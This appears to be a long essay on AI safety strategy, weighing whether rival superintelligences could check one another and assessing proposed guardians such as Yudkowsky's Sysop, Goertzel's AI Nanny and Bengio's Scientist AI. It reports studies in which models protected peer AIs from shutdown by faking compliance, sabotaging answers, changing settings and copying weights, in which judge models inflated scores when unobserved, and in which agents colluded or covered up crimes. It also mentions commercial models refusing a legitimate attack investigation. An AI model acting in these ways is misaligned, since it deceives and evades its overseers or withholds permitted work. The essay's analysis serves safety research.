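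One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The prediction that it might be the last is speculative, and several smaller warnings have come to light since. But the fear is reasonable, because misbehavior serves as a warning only if it happens before agents can do grave harm and somebody notices it.

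The people who did best in 2026 also had help from AI. Hugging Face used it to spot the signs of an intrusion, and then to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Its staff first tried commercial AI systems, but these refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a freely available model they ran on their own computers.

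## Could several superintelligences keep one another in check?

Hugging Face needed AI to keep up with the agents that attacked it. People might similarly rely on some superintelligences to restrain others instead of building a guardian. This would have to keep working through a long series of releases, because one well-behaved superintelligence does not stop anyone from making a bad one.

In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) call a safety method local if it makes one particular AI safe, and global if it ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. They point out that most proposals are local. A laboratory that gives its own AI excellent values still cannot control the values of a competitor's AI.

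Later builders may also take less care. Manhattan Project scientists wrote a report on whether a nuclear explosion could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Some later bomb builders were less cautious. The Soviet Union, for example, exploded a bomb over its own troops. Turchin and colleagues suggest that the first concerted effort to build a superintelligence might likewise be safer than later ones.

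### A hundred releases

If a hundred independent releases each have a 99 per cent chance of going well, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, each release could carry a risk of at most about one in 10,000. It is hard to imagine what evidence could justify that much confidence in a mind nobody fully understands.

Real releases would not be independent, because builders copy one another. Suppose they all use the same training method, and it is equally likely to be sound, so that no release is dangerous, or to have a hidden weakness that gives each release a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. The average risk per release is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in a hundred releases falls to about 43 per cent. If all the releases succeeded or failed together, that chance would be only 1 per cent, but a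 dangerous agent would then have no sound ones to oppose it.

The numbers improve far more if earlier agents can stop later ones. Suppose they stop 99 of every 100 newcomers that would otherwise cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then

1 − 0.99 × 0.9999⁹⁹ ≈ 2 per cent

About half of this comes from the very first release, which has no predecessor to stop it.

### How many people have to cooperate?

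In a 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky sorted strategies for reducing such risks by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group refuses, so he considered it unworkable. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as voters or countries, to cooperate. It can succeed but usually takes decades. A local strategy needs only one team with enough talent and money for a particular task. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he noted, but much easier than pushing through global political change.

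For a majoritarian strategy for AI to work, the first AI built must be unable to do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of friendly AIs must be able to protect people from a few unfriendly ones. If both conditions held, builders could learn from one another's successes, and legislators could make them publish their safety plans or penalise those whose AIs did harm. Some builders would still make mistakes, but people would survive them. Yudkowsky compared this to the world before nuclear and biological weapons, when a few people who broke the rules could do damage but could not cause a global catastrophe.

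He also described an easier case, in which a single friendly AI and human institutions could together fend off any number of unfriendly AIs. This might be possible if the institutions could reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the friendly ones power that the institutions could later take back. However, an AI whose values become dangerous only as its abilities grow would pass any honest test while it was weak, and by the time it failed one, people might be unable to take the power back.

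In the worst case, one AI can destroy humanity despite the friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more. Yudkowsky compared building more AIs in this case to dealing cards from a deck, since anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs, which stands for the AI that destroys humanity. Building AIs that refuse to improve beyond a fixed point doesn't help if they can't stop stronger ones, because people can still build those.

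He thought people could not choose which case they were in, just as they cannot choose the speed of light. That seems too fatalistic. How much damage one AI can do depends partly on conditions when it arrives, which governments could change beforehand by reducing the number of nuclear weapons, securing laboratories and stockpiling protective equipment.

### Rivals who inform on one another

The science-fiction writer David Brin is the best-known advocate of a balance among AIs. He argues in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that people will soon be unable to follow what AIs do, and that only other AIs will be quick enough to catch them cheating or lying. He therefore wants AIs to compete and to report one another's misconduct. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI*, says that rivalry under rules has worked, imperfectly, in markets, democracy, science, courts and sports, and that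 nothing else has ever worked. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* traces the idea to Moravec and describes a future in which people look up at "a great diversity of mega minds, contending with each other, politely".

The proposal's advantage is that the weaker side would not need to match the minds it was trying to restrain. Someone who can't understand a contract can hire a lawyer, and if she distrusts that lawyer, she can hire a second to check the first. She then only has to judge a specific accusation, which is much easier than finding the problem herself. But she can rely on the second lawyer partly because a court could punish both lawyers. Brin accepts that competition needs rules and referees, and wants people to establish them as soon as possible.

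He also thinks that AIs can't be true rivals unless each has a separate identity. This would be hard to arrange. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) explain that AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge at will, and that even today a "single" agent often consists of several instances based on different models. If an AI can give a forbidden job to a copy of itself and then delete the copy, an accuser may not be able to tell which AI did it. Enhanced humans would be easier to hold accountable, since each has one body and can't merge with an accomplice.

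*Friendly AI Society* suggests why even an AI that cared only about paperclips might accept rules. It compares an AI that improves itself faster than its neighbours to an investment fund that earns 20 per cent in nine years out of ten, while other funds earn 10 per cent, but loses everything in the tenth year. If the neighbours can join together and destroy the AI before it gets too far ahead, it might do better to grow slowly and keep the peace.

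The proposal's author accepted that the AIs could no longer be relied on to keep one another in check once one of them could build computers where the others couldn't find them. The author considered this a long-term danger, but a reader pointed out that the long term might be weeks or less.

### Would one project leave the rest behind?

Rivals can restrain one another only if none becomes much stronger than the others combined. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether a single AI project might become that much stronger than its rivals. Yudkowsky thought it could happen very quickly, through an intelligence explosion like the one Good described. Human inventors have improved their tools for thousands of years with much the same brains, but an AI could improve the intelligence that does the inventing.

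Hanson asked his readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. It planned to develop tools that helped improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it was ready to take over the world. He thought a sensible investor would want very good evidence before believing in even a tiny chance of success. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted at most three in history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. He also expected AI projects to gain more by trading their improvements than by developing everything alone.

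Yudkowsky's chapter had used humans as the counterexample. Our ancestors crossed some threshold a little before any other species, and humans ended up with all the advanced technology. But other species could not buy or copy human inventions, whereas AI companies hire one another's staff and read one another's papers.

Whether several superintelligences could keep one another in check depends largely on how fast progress becomes. Suppose one project is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability, by whatever measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 19 per cent more capable. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. Several companies built AI systems of similar ability in the early 2020s, often within months of one another, which fits Hanson's view. But people were still directing most of the research, so those years don't show what would happen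 once AI systems did nearly all of it.

### Copying whatever works

If no project gets far ahead of the others, a majority of well-intentioned agents might be enough to keep the rest in check. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines that an AI with bad aims controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. One might hope that humans would then decide how at least 99 per cent of resources are eventually used.

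Christiano credits the following argument to Jessica Taylor. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at acquiring influence, there are a hundred equally matched players. By symmetry, each can expect a hundredth of the total influence, so the humans together can expect 99 hundredths. The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that an opponent has no winning strategy because the player could have used it first. Christiano assumes that for any plan that would bring the AI lasting influence, an equally large group of humans has a comparable plan, which need not copy the AI's every move. He also assumes that the humans can decide later what to do with the influence they gain.

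To be as effective as the AI, the humans would need equally capable AIs of their own that did what the humans wanted. A group that couldn't understand a complicated plan would have to trust its AI to carry it out, and would get nothing from the plan if the AI wasn't trustworthy. So the assumption still leaves people with the problem of giving AIs good aims, though it suggests they would have to solve it for only most AIs.

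The two sides also have different weaknesses. People need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, so an AI could threaten to ruin the atmosphere, and people could make no equivalent threat. Decent people might also refuse to use blackmail or deliberate cruelty, even when it would work.

Taylor's argument also assumes that the players are dividing a fixed total. A war can shrink that total, perhaps to nothing. An agent with 1 per cent of the world's resources will probably lose a contest for influence, but 1 per cent might be more than enough to destroy what the others have.

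### Harms that are cheaper to do than to prevent

Whether 1 per cent is enough depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which compares the resources needed to do a given harm with those needed to prevent it. Bostrom explored the most worrying possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. As an example, he imagined that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from cheap materials. Nobody knew before the 1930s that this was impossible, so he thinks humanity avoided that outcome partly through luck.

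Nick Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states have only a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any act will appeal to somebody. A balance among superintelligences would look very similar, with many independent powers that have different aims and no authority above them. They would also make new discoveries and inventions much faster than people do.

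Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, sees the same difficulty in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and attempts to alter the climate, because a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve it and to damage it. Even well-behaved superintelligences could therefore make everyone less safe if they published discoveries that a worse-behaved one could use.

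History provides some evidence that weapons tend to appear before defenses against them. Yudkowsky observed that people made guns centuries before bulletproof vests, and used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine. Nothing can yet reliably protect a country from a large nuclear attack, so nuclear states rely on the threat of retaliation. That threat works only if the victim can tell who attacked and the attacker cares about surviving. An AI might hide its identity, and some of the agents in the July 2026 attack accepted that their own runs would probably fail in order to help the others.

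More ability doesn't always favour the attacker, though. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that in some contests it favours attack at first and defence later. Take a program with 100 flaws, and suppose that the attacker finds each flaw with probability *x* and the defender, equally skilled, finds and repairs each with the same probability before the attack. The attacker can then expect to have

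100 × x × (1 − x)

usable flaws. That is 9 when *x* is 10 per cent, 25 when it is 50 per cent, and only about one when it is 99 per cent. So two superintelligences might leave a program safer than two mediocre hackers would. But one flaw may be all an attacker needs, and not every defence is as easy to distribute as a software repair. A vaccine has to reach billions of people, while a pathogen spreads by itself.

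Fear can upset a balance of power even when nobody wants a war. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* discusses *first-strike instability*, in which each side has a reason to attack early because it might lose by waiting. If others believe an AI is about to become powerful enough to take over, they may attack it first, and the AI, expecting this, may attack even sooner. The book concludes that nobody should let such a takeover become plausible. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists destructive conflict and coercion among the ways cooperation between powerful AI systems could fail. A war between superintelligences could kill people even if they weren't its targets.

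### Would AIs report one another?

Brin's proposal depends on AIs being willing to expose wrongdoing by other AIs. The closest experiments give little reason to expect that willingness. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tested eight leading models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another AI and gave it a task that could lead to the other AI being shut down. They never asked the model to protect the other AI.

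*I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a case in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. All eight models tested sometimes protected other AIs. They put deliberate errors in their answers, changed settings to prevent a shutdown, pretended to comply, and copied the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another machine. They protected AIs that had cooperated with them more often than uncooperative ones, in up to 99 per cent of trials.

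In one arrangement, similar to the oversight Brin has in mind, one model judged another. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the judge sometimes pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching, and raised the other model's scores when it thought they weren't.

The 99 per cent figure is the highest rate the researchers found, not an average. The companies and servers were invented, and the models may have treated the exercise as a story or imitated the loyalty found in human writing. A judge that inflates scores is unreliable whatever its reasons. However, the models apparently had nothing to gain from honesty and no reason to see the other AI as a competitor. The study shows how some models behave without the rivalry that Brin proposes to create.

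*Colosseum* (2026) tested for collusion more directly. It gave groups of language-model agents a shared task and measured how far the result fell short of the best the whole group could have achieved. When some agents also had a secret channel, most of the models tended to collude without any prompting. However, they often colluded only "on paper", agreeing on a plan in their messages and then choosing actions that didn't carry it out. This is mildly reassuring, but it also means someone monitoring the agents' messages could raise many false alarms.

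Hardly anyone has studied whether an AI will inform on another AI. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) found perhaps one earlier article that really dealt with enabling AIs to report wrongdoing of any kind. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that AI agents working for a company covered up fraud and violent crime. It also notes that in two earlier tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI, a model could report illegal activity to the authorities without telling its user, but the researchers didn't specify whether it should. Developers have good reason to hesitate, because few customers want an assistant that might report them by mistake. Still, superintelligences can't keep one another in check by informing until somebody decides what they should report and to whom.

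More capable AIs might also be better at colluding. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) considers whether AIs with general human-level ability could make binding agreements, or even merge into one agent that pursued a mixture of their goals. Each would need to know what program the other was really running, and either might lie about it. The post considers such close cooperation unlikely at roughly human levels of intelligence. It is less reassuring about AIs far above that level, which are the ones people would most need to stop from colluding.

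Adding more AIs to watch for attacks helps only while their failures are independent. If ten AIs each independently have a 50 per cent chance of detecting and reporting an attack, all ten will fail to report it about once in a thousand times. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that they all share a blind spot or have agreed to keep quiet, the attack will go unreported at least 5 per cent of the time, however many AIs of the same kind are added.

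### A peace that leaves people out

Even if a balance of power among superintelligences held, it might protect only the superintelligences. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each wanted to keep the others from growing too strong. Their rivalry did not protect Poland, because they could preserve the balance by each taking a share of its territory. By 1795 they had divided the whole country among themselves.

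Competition could also weaken good intentions. *Conversation with plex* (2025) discusses the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which vast machine Minds look after human passengers. One speaker argues that if the Minds competed for power, those that used fewer resources on humans would eventually outgrow those that used more. Suppose one Mind grows by 10 per cent per period and another by 9 per cent because it uses the difference to support people. If they start equal, the first is about two and a half times as large after 100 periods, and nearly a hundred times as large after 500. A rule that every Mind must support 100,000 people wouldn't solve this, because each would look for the way to comply that used the fewest resources. Another speaker compares this to someone who must have a garden to count as a good citizen and makes the smallest one possible, perhaps with plastic.

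However, people may not need many allies. *Indifferent vs false-friendly AIs* describes a large number of AIs that don't care about humans and one that does. The friendly AI might negotiate a small share of the universe's resources for people, which could be enough to support everyone very well. The others would lose little by agreeing. An AI with distorted concern for humans would cause more trouble than the indifferent ones. If it wanted to keep people safe by drugging them and shutting them in bunkers, it would object to their living freely anywhere, so the friendly AI would struggle to reach a compromise with it.

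*Don't put all your eggs in one basket* considers releasing several designs at once in the hope that a friendly one wins. If each of five independent designs has an even chance of being friendly, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will be friendly and the same chance that at least one won't. The plan is therefore sensible if one friendly design is enough to save people from the rest, but reckless if one unfriendly design is enough to kill them anyway.

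### When rivals would be enough

The scientist Yann LeCun has suggested that more powerful defensive AIs could deal with any AIs that people misuse. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* replies that people would first have to learn how to make the defenders reliably good. The defenders would then have to keep a strong advantage, even if making them safe made them slower or more expensive. If they coordinated closely enough to do this, they might in effect become a single ruling power.

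Several superintelligences could keep one another in check well enough to make an appointed guardian unnecessary, but only under demanding conditions. Progress would have to be gradual enough that each new agent faced others nearly as capable before it could do grave harm. The agents would have to see enough of one another's activities to notice an attack, and be able to stop it or repair the damage without unbearable losses. Their training and interests would have to differ enough to keep them from sharing the same flaw or benefiting from the same conspiracy. Enough of their combined power would also have to belong to agents that would use it for ordinary people, even when competitors gained by not doing so.

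Rivals that met all these conditions could detect and stop a dangerous superintelligence, so together they would be a guardian, even though nobody had appointed them. A single superintelligent human released into today's world would have no such rivals, and neither would the first superintelligent AI if it arrived suddenly.

Before relying on superintelligences to keep one another in check, people would also need evidence that the others would act if one attacked. Developers could stage harmless attacks and record which AIs reported them, much as companies test their staff with fake phishing emails. These drills would expose AIs that were careless or easily recruited, but an AI that recognised a drill might report it and still keep quiet about a real attack.

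## What guardians have been proposed, and who would guard them?

Rival superintelligences might watch an attack and do nothing, because stopping it isn't their job. Several writers therefore propose creating a guardian to do it. The guardian should detect a dangerous superintelligence in time, stop it, and do very little else, since a guardian that prevented disasters by locking everyone up would itself do grave harm.

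A guardian would struggle to stop dangerous projects and do little else, because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a guardian watches a million projects a year and one would end in catastrophe. If the guardian mistakes one harmless project in a thousand for a dangerous one, it will stop about a thousand harmless projects for every dangerous one. It could make fewer mistakes by waiting for clearer evidence, but a superintelligence might finish an attack first.

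### An operating system for the solar system

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, hoped that the first superintelligent AI would be friendly, and thought it would then probably become a kind of operating system for the whole solar system. He called it the "Sysop", after the system operator who runs a shared computer. People could do what they liked with their own property until they tried to harm somebody. To show that an all-powerful guardian need not be meddlesome, he imagined a man who never notices the Sysop until he tries to turn some of his matter into a laser aimed at your house, and gets an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy.

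Yudkowsky argued for the Sysop by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are minds running on computers and live in independent communities called polises. The polises are at peace, but he couldn't see why they would stay that way. He thought that if every new superintelligence founded a polis with its own rules, one of them would eventually attack and destroy everyone without a perfect defence. He was already comparing this to turning over cards until the wrong one appears.

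He thought perfect defences would create a worse problem. The rulers of a polis could create trillions of minds and torture them, and nobody outside could break in to stop it. Only a guardian already present in every polis could prevent this.

A guardian with very few rules may still need to watch almost everything. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth, partly so that nobody could create an AI on a home computer and torment it. To enforce that rule, the Sysop would have to know what was happening inside every home computer.

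Yudkowsky didn't think that so much power would corrupt an AI. He argued that people abuse power because evolution gave them specific tendencies to do so, which a designed mind needn't have. He therefore saw no good reason for a friendly AI not to become as powerful as possible as quickly as possible, though he said this depended strictly on power corrupting only humans.

He also left the AI to decide whether to become a Sysop. It would take on the role only if it predicted that doing so would have the best results, and would have to drop the idea if it discovered that no single entity could be trusted with so much power. This is a neat answer to critics of the plan, but it relies on the AI to judge its own trustworthiness, and an AI with slightly wrong values would probably decide that it could be trusted.

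### A nanny for two hundred years

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a limited guardian that would protect people from their own technology while they worked out how to create something better. He thought engineers could build it within a couple of decades if they tried hard enough, whereas nobody had any idea how to build the kind of friendly superintelligence that Yudkowsky wanted.

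The Nanny would have access to powerful surveillance systems, both online and in the physical world. It would control a huge number of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. Its programmers would give it explicit goals, including these:

- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, housing and computers
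- prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
- avoid changing its goals, or changing its own intelligence quickly
- listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misinterpreted its goals
- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

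Goertzel based his case for building an AI Nanny on five premises. The first is that halting the advance of technology is impractical. The second and third are that, as technology advances, small groups will be able to do more damage with less money and intelligence, and people will become less able to monitor what others are developing. The fourth is that a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good future by itself. The fifth is that a permanent or very long limit on new technology would be undesirable. He described the fifth as a value judgement and the others as likely but uncertain.

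He called the Nanny "odious", as he thought government was, but argued that people need both for similar reasons. He answered only "Oops" when critics asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch.

The Nanny would do far more than a guardian has to. An agent that also abolishes disease and scarcity would end up running hospitals, farms and factories, so people would depend on it for their food as well as their safety. That dependence would make it harder to switch off, even if it allowed anyone to try.

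Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, calls the AI Nanny's intelligence "mildly superhuman", but the earlier essay suggests that the Nanny might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. Most people would call that a superintelligence. The 2012 article also considers a Nanny that holds back further progress for ever, which would conflict with his fifth premise.

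### A single power at the top

The Sysop and the Nanny would both be *singletons*. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its territory. A democratic world government, a dictator or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton.

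A singleton could end arms races and other contests that independent powers find hard to stop, which is why the idea appeals to people who accept Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. But nothing in the definition requires a singleton to rule well, and one that can defeat every threat to its supremacy can also defeat people with excellent reasons to replace it.

In principle, a guardian could have less power than that. Police can arrest a murderer but must still obey a judge. But a guardian that can stop a superintelligence can probably ignore a judge, unless the judge controls something equally powerful.

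### Who guards the guardian?

A guardian would probably have to be a superintelligence itself to stop one that is already free. Somebody would have to release that guardian with no guardian watching it. They could build a second guardian to watch the first, but then the second would need watching too. So anyone who believes people must never release a superintelligence without a guardian can't consistently release the first guardian.

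The problem is less severe if the guardian only has to prevent people from building a superintelligence, because it then needs just enough ability to outwit human engineers. Goertzel gave roughly this reply to critics who asked how the Nanny would recognise an invention more intelligent than itself. He compared the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

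The reply works only if the Nanny is built first. One of Goertzel's readers pointed out that while his team was designing it, other teams would be building their own AIs. Several might appear at about the same time, and the Nanny might not be the most powerful.

### A guard that only predicts

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the difficulty by giving the guard a much narrower task. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without having any goals in it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that a statement was true, taking into account that several theories might fit.

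Such a system could vet the actions of other AIs. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm. If the estimate was above a set limit, the agent's computer would block the action.

The limit would have to be extremely low, because small risks add up over many actions, as they do over many releases. If an agent took a million independent actions, each carrying the maximum permitted risk, the limit would have to be about one in a hundred million to keep the total risk below 1 per cent. Few people would trust an estimate of so small a probability, and an agent under such a strict limit might be unable to do much useful work.

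An older objection to safe systems with narrow tasks appears in the article *FAI-complete*, which describes an argument by Yudkowsky about an AI that only answers questions. Its users could ask it "What should I do?", and if it could answer correctly, its builders would already have solved the problem of making a friendly AI. The article makes a similar point about AI that works only as a tool, which would still have to decide how many resources to use and how to present its results.

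Bengio's guard would have an easier question to answer, because its owners could define serious harm fairly plainly, for example as more than a thousand deaths. The guard would only need to predict deaths, not care about them, so the usual worry about an AI that understands harm without caring about it doesn't apply here. I therefore find Bengio's proposal the most promising of those that use AI.

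However, the guard can block only the actions that somebody sends to it. It would make a developer's own agents safer, but it couldn't stop an agent whose owner had never connected it to a guard. A government would have to make every developer use one and catch those who didn't, so the government would still do most of the guarding. The guard has no goals of its own, but somebody could steal a copy, ask it which of ten thousand plans was most likely to overthrow the government, and carry out that plan.

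### Is a safe Nanny any easier?

Goertzel discussed the Nanny with Anissimov in April 2011, some months before he published his essay. He was sure he could design one that worked properly, and Anissimov challenged his confidence. Goertzel's better point was that building a Nanny would probably require less understanding than building an AI that had to keep its goals stable while it rewrote itself. His essay adds that keeping goals stable in this way raises very difficult philosophical and technical problems, and that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself always involves great uncertainty.

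Muehlhauser and Salamon made the best-known objection in 2012. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, summarises their argument that programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. In March of that year, Goertzel complained to Muehlhauser that the objection came without any reasons. He repeated that a Nanny could be significantly more intelligent than people without being designed to modify itself radically. Muehlhauser later said, more cautiously, that a Nanny *may* be as hard to build as a friendly superintelligence, even if it sounds easier in plain English.

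Goertzel seems right that a Nanny would avoid one hard problem by barely changing itself, but he still needs to solve the others. The Nanny has to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them. It would therefore have to predict what billions of people would think of a plan they had never heard of, and their answers might depend on who explained it and how. Its builders would also need good reason to believe it had the goals they meant to give it.

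On that last problem, Goertzel conceded that turning an AI into a Nanny might be much harder if its designers had only a weak understanding of how it worked inside, as with an AI that closely copied the human brain. He expected programmers to write out the goals of advanced AI explicitly. But the most capable systems of 2026 got their goals from training, so his reply doesn't cover the systems people would actually use.

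Goertzel also denied that a Nanny would seek more power. He said Omohundro's argument about common instrumental goals applies mainly to AIs that compete with equals, and a Nanny would have no equals. I don't think the argument depends on competition. A machine that calculates the digits of pi can use extra computers even if it has no rivals, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues also concern an agent without rivals.

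Some critics think the worry about well-meaning guardians is confused. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore examines stories in which an AI programmed to be friendly does something monstrous, such as drugging everyone to make them happy. He argues that these stories are logically incoherent and that such an AI would immediately notice the fault in its own design.

It might well notice the fault, but it would also have to want to correct it. A machine with the goal of producing a certain chemical in people's brains would see that its programmers had meant something else, but might pursue that goal anyway. If Loosemore is right that an intelligent system would repair its own goals, that also counts against part of Goertzel's design, because the Nanny has a strong inhibition against changing its goals. The Nanny's duty to listen to suggestions might help, but Goertzel admitted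 that it could misinterpret that duty too.

### Limits on the guardian

People could try to make a guardian safer by keeping its lead over humans small. In 2001, Yudkowsky described a simple way to do this for any AI that improves itself. Suppose the AI normally makes a thousand improvements a day. If it reaches 50,000 that its programmers haven't checked, it stops improving and calls them. If the number somehow reaches 51,000, the program saves its state and shuts down.

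He considered this worth having but called it makeshift. A more mature AI could notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and treat this as a fault to fix. He argued that, beyond a certain point, such safeguards work only if the AI agrees with them. He thought any method that relied on an AI's limited intelligence would fail in the long run.

The smaller a guardian's lead over people, the more easily they can check it, but the less likely it is to beat a superintelligence that somebody has built in secret. The guardian's builders would be relying on it never to miss one.

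A time limit is attractive because people have sometimes kept to one, but it would be harder to enforce on a Nanny than on a human ruler. By custom, a Roman dictator held emergency powers for no more than six months, and for about three centuries dictators gave them up. Julius Caesar, whose armies had beaten his rivals, became dictator for life in 44 BC, and senators stabbed him to death within weeks. Nobody could remove a Nanny that way if it had copies in many places and an army of robots.

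Goertzel's 200-year limit is also a problem because nobody alive at the launch would live to see it expire, unless the Nanny had abolished death in time. Goertzel suggested that if people still hadn't solved the hard problems by then, they could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries.

The handover would also be a dangerous release. The Nanny has to give control to an AI more intelligent than itself, so either the Nanny or the people it protects would have to decide whether that AI was safe. The Nanny was supposed to postpone this decision until people were ready for it. The delay would help if people used the 200 years to learn how to make the decision, but a comfortable population might stop working on the problem.

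Several guardians might restrain one another. Suppose there are three, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having bad aims, and any drastic action requires two of them to agree. The chance that at least two are bad is 2.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single guardian. But if any one of them could do grave harm alone, the chance that at least one is bad would be 27 per cent, so three guardians would be riskier than one.

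To get the lower figure, people would have to ensure that no guardian could act alone. Armies do this with nuclear missiles by requiring two officers to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach. It would be much harder to build a lock that a superintelligence couldn't open by itself, or to stop two of the three guardians from making a deal. Two of Goertzel's readers thought of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart, called Guardian, and the two take over the world.

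### People as guardians

Human institutions can avoid the regress by stopping a superintelligence before anyone builds it, because they then deal only with other people. Goertzel didn't think this would work. He argued that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see a fantastic opportunity rather than an example to follow. He also thought regulators were too slow and unsophisticated to enforce a selective ban. His argument about China and Russia is persuasive against one country stopping alone, but much less so against a treaty that bound all three and let each inspect the others.

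The history of nuclear weapons shows how such treaties can fail. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites and reports violations, but it has no force of its own. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years of warning but didn't prevent the test.

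So noticing a violation can be much easier than stopping it. But the same history is encouraging, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. Bombs need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make in secret. The most capable AI similarly needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

That advantage may not last. Suppose training a superintelligence takes 100,000 chips at first, and better methods halve this number every year. After ten years, it would take about a hundred. Inspectors who began by watching a few dozen enormous buildings would then have to watch ordinary offices. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also want governments to stop the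 publication of research into better methods, which would seriously restrict science.

A ban would offer little protection against a superintelligent human. Inspectors could visit fertility clinics and laboratories, but once an enhanced person existed, they couldn't ethically seize her. A body that licensed releases would have to judge whether each superintelligence was benign, and it would have no better way to do this than the developers had.

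### Evaluators and a slower pace

The most prominent proposals of 2026 give people a smaller part of the guardian's job. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Dario Amodei published on 12 September, proposed that independent evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they develop AI, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

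Embedded evaluators could help people notice a threat. The outsiders who examined the attack on Hugging Face arrived after it was over and had six days to work. Evaluators already working in the building might have seen the agents' messages in May. But they would need authority to stop a training run or block a release, and a company that had let them in voluntarily could ask them to leave. They would also know little about a secret project at a company that had never invited them.

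A slower pace would give evaluators and legislators more time to act. But it depends on nearly everyone agreeing to slow down, and they hadn't agreed. Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days after the essay that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Even if everyone had agreed, slower development might only delay the release of a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

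### When is the gamble worth taking?

A guardian doesn't have to be perfectly safe to be worth building, since doing without one is also risky. Let *r* be the chance of a catastrophe if there is no guardian, and *s* the chance that a catastrophe happens despite a working guardian. Let *g* be the chance that the guardian is itself the catastrophe. A guardian reduces the total risk only if

g + (1 − g)s < r

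which means that *g* must be below (r − s)/(1 − s). Suppose, purely for illustration, that *r* is 0.30 and *s* is 0.05. Then *g* must be below about 0.26. A guardian with a one in five chance of destroying everyone would pass this test, because the total risk would be 24 per cent instead of 30. If *r* were only 0.06, *g* would have to be below about 0.01.

People who expect disaster without a guardian should therefore accept a much more dangerous guardian than people who don't. But the two risks are likely to rise together. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, *r* is high, and so is *g*, because the people who build the guardian won't know how to make it safe either.

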